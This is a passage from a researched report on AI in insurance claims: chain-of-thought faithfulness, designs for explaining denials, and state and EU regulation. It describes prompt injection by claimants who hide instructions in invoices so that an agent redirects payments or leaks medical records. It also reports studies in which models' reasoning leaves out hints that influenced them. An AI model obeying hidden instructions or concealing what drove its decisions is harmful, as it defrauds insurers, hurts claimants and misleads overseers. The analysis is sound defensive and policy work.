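The answers mentioned the hint in about a third of the cases. An insurer that wants to know what influenced its model should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the letter, though the reasoning omitted the hint in about one case in eight.

Two kinds of hint in Young's study resemble what a claims model would read. Models disclosed a hint that flattered someone's stated opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim file may contain an adjuster's early guess that a leak was slow. Models disclosed a hint to stay consistent with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. If an insurer gives an appeal to the same model along with the model's original denial, that denial could sway the model, and the new letter might not mention it.

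These figures depend on how researchers classify cases. Young found that three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The questions came from academic exams, where a hint has nothing to do with the right answer. An adjuster's note is legitimate evidence, so a model might mention it more often. Nobody appears to have run the experiment on claim files.

Some researchers think the method is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can leave out the hint and still be faithful, and that a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people spot dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't reflect everything the model computed.

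Those are good reasons to keep reading what models write, but they help an insurer less. If an insurer must list all the bases for a denial, leaving one out is itself a failure.

### One denied claim, two designs

The design an insurer chooses affects what a customer can challenge. In an invented example, a homeowner claims $9,000 for a kitchen floor, with a $1,000 deductible. Her policy covers sudden leaks but excludes leaks that last 14 days or more. She says the pipe split overnight. The plumber's report describes a split pipe and an old stain on one joist, and the file lists two water claims she made years ago.

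In the model-decides design, the model reads the whole file and recommends a denial, an adjuster approves it, and the model writes the letter. The letter cites the exclusion and gives the old stain as evidence of a long-running leak. It refers to the policy and to a fact, so it appears to meet Virginia's and California's requirements. But the two earlier claims may have influenced the recommendation, and the letter could read the same either way.

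The homeowner appeals with a receipt showing that the stain dates from a repair three years ago, which disproves the only reason the insurer gave her. When the insurer runs the file again, the model may approve the claim or deny it for a new reason, such as a gap in her account. Neither result shows why the model first denied the claim.

The insurer could test whether the earlier claims affected the decision by running the original file through the model 20 times with them and 20 times without them. If denials fell from 18 to 6, the earlier claims mattered. But this method tests only one suspected influence at a time, and the homeowner can't run the test herself.

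In the rule-decides design, the model only fills in a form, citing the source page for each entry. An ordinary program then applies the insurer's written rule, which here treats any stain from before the reported date as a sign of a leak lasting 14 days or more, unless other evidence explains the stain. The form lists such a stain, from page 2 of the plumber's report, and no other explanation for it, so the program denies the claim. The letter comes from a template that prints the rule, the exclusion and the entries that triggered it.

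The homeowner sends the same receipt. An adjuster checks it and corrects the entry, and the program returns $9,000 − $1,000 = $8,000. The homeowner could also challenge the rule itself, because one stained joist is weak evidence of a 14-day leak. A regulator could ask how many claims the rule had denied.

| What an appeal could check | Model decides, then writes the letter | Rule decides from extracted facts |
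|---|---|---|
| Whether the policy contains the exclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the cited fact is in the file | Yes | Yes |
| Whether that fact produced the denial | Only by rerunning the model many times | Yes, by running the rule |
| Whether correcting the fact would change the result | Not reliably | Yes |
| Whether the model missed another relevant fact | Only by reading the file | Only by reading the file |

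Having a rule decide the claim would also make the European standard easier to meet, because the insurer could tell the homeowner that it would have paid $8,000 if she had explained the stain.

Young describes an academic counterpart to this design, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code. Running the code then gives the answer. Readers can inspect the code, which is a faithful explanation by construction because it produced the answer.

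The last row of the table shows the design's main weakness. If the plumber had also described a fresh break on page 3 and the model left it out, the form would look complete. Reading errors are common enough to matter. The best models on the *InsClaimBench* test got every rule right in only about a third of files. The earlier claims could still influence how the model fills in the form, so the insurer should not give them to the model unless a rule uses them.

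### When a true reason is not enough

Even when rules make the decision, a language model can write a poor letter explaining it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested this with seven rule systems, three that decide eligibility for US public benefits and four that decide computer access. Twenty language models received the rules, a request and the denial, and wrote 141,750 explanations.

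In one case, a family that applied for public housing was ineligible for two reasons. Its net assets exceeded the $100,000 limit, and it owned a suitable home. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was accurate and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again for owning the home.

Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if changing only the facts it mentioned could turn the denial into an approval. When a denial had several reasons, naming only one correct reason almost never met this standard in six of the seven rule systems. The five most advanced models met it in 92% to 99% of denials with more than one reason, while the weakest model met it in 23%. The standard prompt asked for only two to four sentences, which may have encouraged models to leave out reasons. With four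 or more independent reasons, even most of the models that reasoned at length met the standard less than 80% of the time.

The usual checks ask language models whether the reasons are correct. The models approved nearly every explanation, because the reasons were correct even when acting on them would not work. When a strong model was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, it came close to the exact answer.

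The homeowner could have the same trouble if she had also reported the damage after a deadline in her policy. If the letter mentioned only the stain, she would look for the receipt, and the insurer would then deny the claim for lateness. That letter would not meet California's requirement to list all bases for a denial, or arguably Colorado's standard, which applies only where the insurer used external consumer data. The insurer can avoid this by having the program print every rule that the claim failed. Asking the language model to list every rule also helped each open-weight model that had room to improve, but this is unnecessary when a program has already checked the rules.

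### Judgments that no rule can make

The rule-decides design works only if the form records facts that people can check without settling the whole case. If the form had a single entry for whether the leak was sudden, the model would decide the claim by filling it in, and the rule would add nothing. The letter would be faithful to the rule but would not show the model's reasoning behind that entry. Young similarly notes that Lyu's method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code.

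Medical necessity is the hardest case. Suppose a health insurer's rule covers a knee scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. A patient stopped after three weeks because the exercises aggravated her heart condition. The model correctly records three weeks, the insurer denies the scan under its rule, and the denial letter gives the true reason. A doctor who read the file would see that she could not have completed six weeks. The insurer could add an exception for heart conditions, but other patients will have other reasons for stopping early. If the rule instead depended on an entry for "medically necessary", the model would be making the doctor's judgment.

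An explanation can therefore be faithful even when the decision is bad. In the lawsuit described earlier, Cigna's PxDx tool compared procedure codes with a list, so the reason for a flag was easy to state. Members complained that no doctor had judged their cases.

Other judgments raise the same difficulty, including whether a claimant took reasonable care, whether an account of a theft is believable and whether a repair price is fair. An insurer can still use rules to approve the clear cases and send the rest to a person. California's law allows only a licensed professional to make denials on grounds of medical necessity.

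A language model could then draft the letter from the doctor's recorded reasons, but it might add a reason the doctor never gave. If the doctor wrote only that physiotherapy had been too short, the model might add that the scan was unlikely to change the treatment, a common reason in such letters. The insurer can catch this by comparing each reason in a sample of letters with the doctor's notes, but only if the doctor wrote the notes before the model drafted the letter.

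## What do state insurance regulators require of insurers that use AI?

Most states that have acted expect insurers to keep written records of how they control their AI systems and to show those records to examiners on request. Regulators have rarely banned specific uses of AI, because existing law on unfair discrimination and claims handling applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Colorado's binding regulation sets more detailed duties but applies only to AI that uses external consumer data, so it may not cover a language model that reads only a claim file. Prompt injection is not mentioned in the Colorado regulation, Connecticut's version of the national guidance, or the latest draft of the examiners' questionnaire.

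### Guidance that rests on existing law

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on 4 December 2023. Connecticut was the third state to issue its own version, after Alaska and New Hampshire, according to JD Supra. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had done so by early 2026. States probably moved quickly in part because an insurance commissioner can issue a bulletin alone, while a model law has to pass a legislature.

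Regulators use bulletins to tell companies how they interpret existing law. According to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, the NAIC treats AI as a tool, so an insurer has the same legal duties whether an employee, an algorithm or an outside vendor made the decision.

The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) closely follows existing law. Its central term, "adverse consumer outcome," means a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates an insurance standard the department already enforces. For example, if a model denies a claim that nobody reasonably investigated, the denial counts because the law on claims practices forbids it. The bulletin does not settle the dispute over proxy discrimination, which still depends on each state's rate law.

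Regulators also have a legal reason for restraint, since Washington State's commissioner lost in court when he tried to ban credit-based pricing without the legislature. New York's circular letter on underwriting and pricing, like the model bulletin, interprets existing law. A model law could add new prohibitions, and the NAIC's working group on AI discussed next steps on one in September 2025, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025).

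### The written programme

Connecticut's text closely follows the NAIC's, so it is a good guide to what the adopting states ask for. Every insurer licensed in the state should have a written programme for AI systems that "make or support" regulated decisions. "Support" covers even a language model that only summarises files for adjusters. Senior managers who answer to the board are responsible for the programme, which should cover each system from design to retirement.

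The programme should include an inventory of predictive models, records of where the models' data came from, and methods for finding errors and unfair discrimination. Insurers should test systems before and after launch, for example by comparing a model's results with expert reviewers' decisions. They should also watch for model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) and have procedures for telling consumers that AI is in use.

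Each insurer decides how strict these controls are based on its own assessment of the risk. It should consider the type of decision, the possible harm, how much people take part in the final decision, how well it can explain results to the consumer, and how much it relies on vendors. This lets an insurer put less effort into a low-stakes tool, but it also lets one that overrates its human review adopt lighter controls. For example, an insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial could still report that a doctor made the final decision.

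Much of the detail concerns predictive models, which the bulletin defines as tools that find patterns in historical data and predict outcomes. That definition suits a pricing formula better than a model that reads an invoice. Connecticut's bulletin defines generative AI but otherwise mentions it only in noting that testing should suit the type of system.

The department also states that its goal is "not to prescribe specific practices", and an insurer may show compliance in other ways. But Connecticut requires insurers based in the state to certify every year, starting in September 2024, that they comply with the laws that apply to their AI. The law firm Day Pitney identifies this requirement as a departure from the NAIC's text. An insurer that uses other methods to show compliance must describe them.

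The bulletin matters most during a market conduct examination, in which a state reviews how an insurer treats its customers. Examiners can ask for the written programme, the model inventory, test results, vendor contracts and the thresholds a particular model uses. Failing to follow the bulletin is not itself an offence, but an insurer without records would struggle to show that a disputed denial followed a reasonable investigation.

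### A questionnaire for examiners

The bulletin covers what examiners may request but not how to review it, so the NAIC began drafting a standard set of questions in 2025. In 2026 it renamed the set from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, explained in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* that regulators do not have to use the supplement.

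Twelve states began testing the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), states used it in market conduct examinations, financial examinations and more general inquiries. Each state chose which companies to question and could change the questions. Scott Kosnoff, an insurance lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, thought regulators mostly wanted "to get smart about how insurers are using AI".

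The fifth draft, which the NAIC (2026) presented on 31 August, has four parts:

| Part | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | Number of AI systems in each area of the business, and number of models that directly affect consumers or materially affect finances, with GLMs, generative or agentic models, and other models counted separately |
| B | The written AI programme, including board reporting, testing, vendor oversight and how staff find and fix errors |
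| C | For each high-risk model, its name and version, its maker, whether the insurer can modify it, its limits, its latest test and any legal action over it |
| D | Which of 24 listed types of data the models use, from aerial images to race, and where the data come from |

Part A would fill a gap in the NAIC's earlier surveys, which did not separate language models from other AI. The summer draft also added guidance on machine learning in general, including generalized linear models. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported a wider scope for the pilot in September.

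A hypothetical claims department uses boosted trees to suggest which claims to investigate for fraud, a language model to summarise files, and an agent to pay windscreen claims. It would report three systems in use. The agent clearly has a direct effect on consumers because it decides without a person, and the fraud model counts too because it suggests a decision to a person. The summariser is harder to classify because the draft counts models that "augment or automate" decisions but uses a separate term, "support", for systems that provide information without suggesting what to do. The insurer could therefore record no direct effect for the summariser, even if its summary of a water-damage claim omits a plumber's note about corrosion and the omission determines the outcome.

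The examiner could still notice the summariser counted in the total number of systems or listed in the model inventory, and ask about it. But the company sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk and therefore belong in Part C.

Part D has a similar weakness with language models. It lists credit scores, driving behaviour, medical data and image analysis, but has no row for the text of invoices, claimants' statements or adjusters' notes, though a regulator can add one. It also covers the data used to train models, but an insurer that rents a language model usually doesn't know what the maker trained it on.

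Part B has the most useful questions for claims. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer must discuss whether a person is involved, whether the volume of transactions is high, how it finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. If an insurer introduces file summaries and cuts half its adjusters, the rest may have too little time to open the files.

The draft has no question about how often reviewers overrule the model, which would be a better test of whether the review works. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best suggested something similar in an August presentation to the NAIC's working group. He wanted insurers to show a real case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He said the answer he hears most often about governance is that a human is in the loop, but he hears it mainly in conversation and has seen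 little documentation.

The questionnaire also covers the insurer's finances, since a faulty model could lead it to underprice policies or misestimate what it owes. In late 2026, California separately finalised a rule that requires insurers to assess how AI, among other risks, could affect their financial condition, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

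The working group planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn and a vote on a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting (PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*). States would still be free to ignore it. States also keep companies' answers confidential, so the public may never learn from them the kind of information journalists uncovered about Cigna's review times.

### Who answers for a vendor's model?

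The insurer is responsible for the AI it gets from vendors under all of these rules. Connecticut's bulletin expects insurers to check vendors before buying. It also expects them to seek contracts that allow audits and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available". A small insurer has little chance of getting audit rights from one of the largest AI companies, and Imsirovic noted that it can be hard to get the right to test a system or to be told of important updates.

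Notice of updates matters because a vendor can change a system without any action by the insurer. In tests by Simpson and his co-authors, a model's answers changed within a month although its name stayed the same. In Part C, regulators ask for a model's version and the date of its last test, which would reveal whether an insurer had validated a system once and never tested it again. They would miss a change the vendor made without changing the version name, unless the insurer reran its own tests.

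The NAIC has been working on a registry of companies that supply AI models and data to insurers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It is meant to show regulators which outside models and data insurers use. If forty insurers use the same model to read repair invoices, and it overlooks one kind of evidence, all forty may make the same mistake, but each will see only its own share of the complaints. Once one insurer reported the fault, regulators could use the registry to find the others.

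A regulator could not judge a model's quality from a registry alone. Under the rules on credit-based insurance scores, insurers had to file their scoring models with the state, and an examiner could study the formula. An examiner could learn very little from a language model's billions of parameters, so it would be more useful for insurers to file their prompts and test results. In *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, Fenwick expected a draft model law on outside data and models in 2026, which could impose duties directly on vendors.

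### Colorado's binding regulation

Colorado's first governance regulation under SB 21-169, its 2021 statute on external consumer data, took effect in November 2023 and covered only life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended it to health and private car insurers, but not home insurers, from 15 October 2025. The newly covered insurers had to report their progress by 1 December 2025 and comply fully by 1 July 2026.

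The definition of external consumer data depends on the line of insurance. For life, car and health insurers, it includes credit scores, social media habits, purchases, locations, home ownership, education and court records. Telematics data also count for car insurers, and occupation counts for life insurers unless it bears directly on a person's likely lifespan or health. Medical records do not count for health insurers.

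An insurer that uses such data, or a model that uses them, must have a framework for finding out whether they cause unfair discrimination by race. The duties are more specific than the bulletin's:

- The board or one of its committees oversees the framework, and senior managers get regular reports.
- A group drawn from legal, actuarial, underwriting, data science and other staff governs the data and models.
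- The insurer keeps a current inventory of every external data source and every model that uses one, with version control, and explains each material change.
- It monitors how the models perform, including drift.
- It documents how it chooses vendors and reviews the whole framework every year.

Version control is the most valuable of these duties for anyone who has to reconstruct an old decision, as Texas did with credit scores.

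An officer must sign a yearly compliance report, or the company must submit a plan to correct what is missing. The report must cover thirteen components in no more than ten pages. It serves mainly to put a named role and a signature behind the claim of compliance, and the state can demand the underlying documents. Possible sanctions include fines, orders to stop a practice and the loss of a licence, all stronger than anything in the model bulletin.

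Testing is the weakest part of Colorado's regulation because the state has not yet adopted the tests the regulation refers to. Until it does, a car insurer can have a complete inventory and careful board oversight without measuring whether its prices differ by race.

### A model that reads only the insurer's own files

An insurer that uses no external consumer data is exempt from Colorado's framework if an officer signs a statement saying so and renews it every December. An insurer that prices with credit scores has to apply the framework only to those scores and the models that use them. Its claims department could use a language model to read accident statements and propose payments without listing the model in the inventory the framework requires, as long as the model doesn't use the scores.

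The exemption for medical records matters most in health insurance. The regulation makes a doctor or other provider ultimately responsible when external data, or models that use them, inform a refusal of prior authorization. That protection would not cover a language model that judged requests from medical records alone. Patients would then have to rely on other laws, such as the statutes in California and elsewhere that allow only clinicians to make these denials.

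The regulation does not settle whether an address supplied by the customer counts as external data. "Locations" are on the list of external data, and nearly every application and claim file contains an address. An insurer could argue that the customer is not an outside source. A regulator could reply that a language model adds outside knowledge to the address, because its training text described the neighbourhood.

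The model bulletin covers any AI system that makes or supports a regulated decision, whatever data it uses. A language model that reads only claim files is therefore subject to the bulletin in states that adopted it, but may fall outside Colorado's stricter rule.

| | Connecticut's version of the bulletin | Examiners' questionnaire (August 2026 draft) | Colorado's regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of insurance | All | All | Life, private car, health |
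| Binding? | No, but the yearly certification is | No new duties, but an examiner can demand answers | Yes |
| Covers a language model that uses no external consumer data? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Mentions prompt injection? | No | No | No |

Some existing questions relate indirectly to hidden instructions. Connecticut expects insurers to protect models from unauthorised access, but a claimant can hide an instruction in an invoice and submit it through the normal channel without any such access. The questionnaire asks how a company assesses the autonomy and reversibility of its systems, and an insurer could answer by describing its limits on the payments an AI agent can make.

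These rules may not address prompt injection partly because they are meant mainly to protect consumers, while an invoice with hidden instructions usually harms the insurer. Consumers can be harmed too. Hidden text in another driver's statement can hurt an honest claimant, and an insurer that loses money to repeated false invoices may raise premiums to cover its losses.

The risk is growing as agents gain access to money. Imsirovic told regulators about a study of AI agent tools by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which found that the number of servers (programs that give agents access to tools) able to carry out payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. States can add their own questions to the questionnaire. They could cover much of the danger by asking whether the insurer compares a document's stored text with the visible page, and whether the model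 that reads an invoice can also pay it.

### Connecticut's proposal

Rodriguez reports that in December 2026 Connecticut proposed requiring insurers to test AI in underwriting and claims continually and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. The proposal goes beyond the state's 2024 bulletin, which mentions retesting only "as necessary" and does not mention stopping a system.

Ongoing tests would help detect unannounced changes to a model, which a yearly test could miss for months. Their usefulness for assessing fairness would depend on whether insurers had to compare results across groups, and on what data they used for the comparison.

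The power to halt a system would help most when an agent exceeds its authority. If a hidden instruction made an agent change a payee or email a medical record, a well-designed control could block the action. A payment takes seconds, so a person would usually be too late to stop it, and the control has to run automatically before the money leaves.

A halt mechanism would do little about the invented $8,000 payment for a slow leak, because nothing about the action itself would look unauthorised.

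### Objections from both sides

Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers' trade groups resisted the questionnaire before the pilot began. One of the public comments the NAIC collected was a marked-up copy of the second draft with "direct" inserted before "consumer risk". The definition of direct consumer impact in the regulators' fifth draft leaves out most internal and administrative tools.

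A second worry was that companies would treat the questions as requirements. For example, if an examiner asks whether the board approved the AI programme, a company may feel that it has to get board approval. In February 2026 the regulators discussed wording that said the questions do not create new requirements, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). At the same meeting the working group's chair, Nathan Houdek, defended a broad pilot as a way to gather information before narrowing the scope.

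The treatment of GLMs was also contentious. Regulators in many states already review these formulas when a company files its rates, and asking about them again could give examiners too much paperwork about the best-understood models in the industry. But the new draft notes that GLMs can also cause unfair discrimination. Counting them in a separate column is a sensible compromise because examiners can then choose to look only at the newer systems. Companies may also refer examiners to answers they gave another state, if those are still current.

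For consumers, the bigger problem is that the questionnaire asks far more about procedures than results, so an insurer can describe a careful process without showing how it affected people. An insurer has to discuss its testing for unfair discrimination, but the draft sets no testing method and no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. Part D asks whether a model uses race as an input. An insurer that deleted the race field would leave that row blank, even if other inputs acted as proxies for race. Consumer groups had a related complaint in the credit-score dispute, that insurers did not have to explain why a factor predicted claims.

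Both complaints could be met if insurers answered fewer questions about their committees and reported more figures, such as denial rates by group and the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers changed. Insurers would have less to write but would face more legal risk, so they may well prefer to keep answering questions about committees.

### Could the federal government block these rules?

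In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for legislation to override them. According to Respan's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the order set off a dispute between federal and state governments that insurers now have to plan around. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway and Congress had stalled, according to Levy's *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (2026).

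An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these insurance rules stay in force unless a court or Congress acts. The order listed subjects that the proposed legislation should leave to the states, including child safety but not insurance.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act would normally protect state insurance rules from a general federal law on AI, but not from one that specifically addressed insurance. A court might also have to decide whether a particular rule regulates insurance or AI. There is a strong case that Colorado's regulation is insurance regulation, because it is based on an insurance statute and applies only to insurers.

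The model bulletin would be even harder to block because its legal force comes from old laws against unfair claims practices and unfairly discriminatory rates, which apply equally to human adjusters. If Congress barred states from regulating AI as such, an insurer that wrongly denied a claim would still have broken those laws. However, examiners might lose the power to demand an inventory of the insurer's AI systems, which would make it harder to learn how the insurer reached its decision.

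### The EU AI Act

The European Union has passed a general law on AI, the AI Act, instead of relying mainly on insurance regulators. The Act lists assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance as a high-risk use. A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. An insurer that uses it must monitor it and, before first use, assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Someone refused cover could ask the insurer to explain the system's role in the decision.

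That entry does not cover car and home insurance or private insurers' claim decisions. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, expects insurers to govern such uses under existing insurance law, in proportion to the risk, which is close to the NAIC's approach. The Act also exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and evaluating someone's health can count as profiling, so a model that extracts facts from a life insurance application may not qualify.

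The Act comes closer to addressing prompt injection than the American texts do. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their results, with measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. Text hidden in a medical record sent with a life insurance application would be such an input.

Mills gives August 2026 as the Act's effective date and €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue as the maximum penalty. That penalty applies to practices the Act bans outright, while the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. The insurance duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the date they take effect depends on whether that proposal is adopted.
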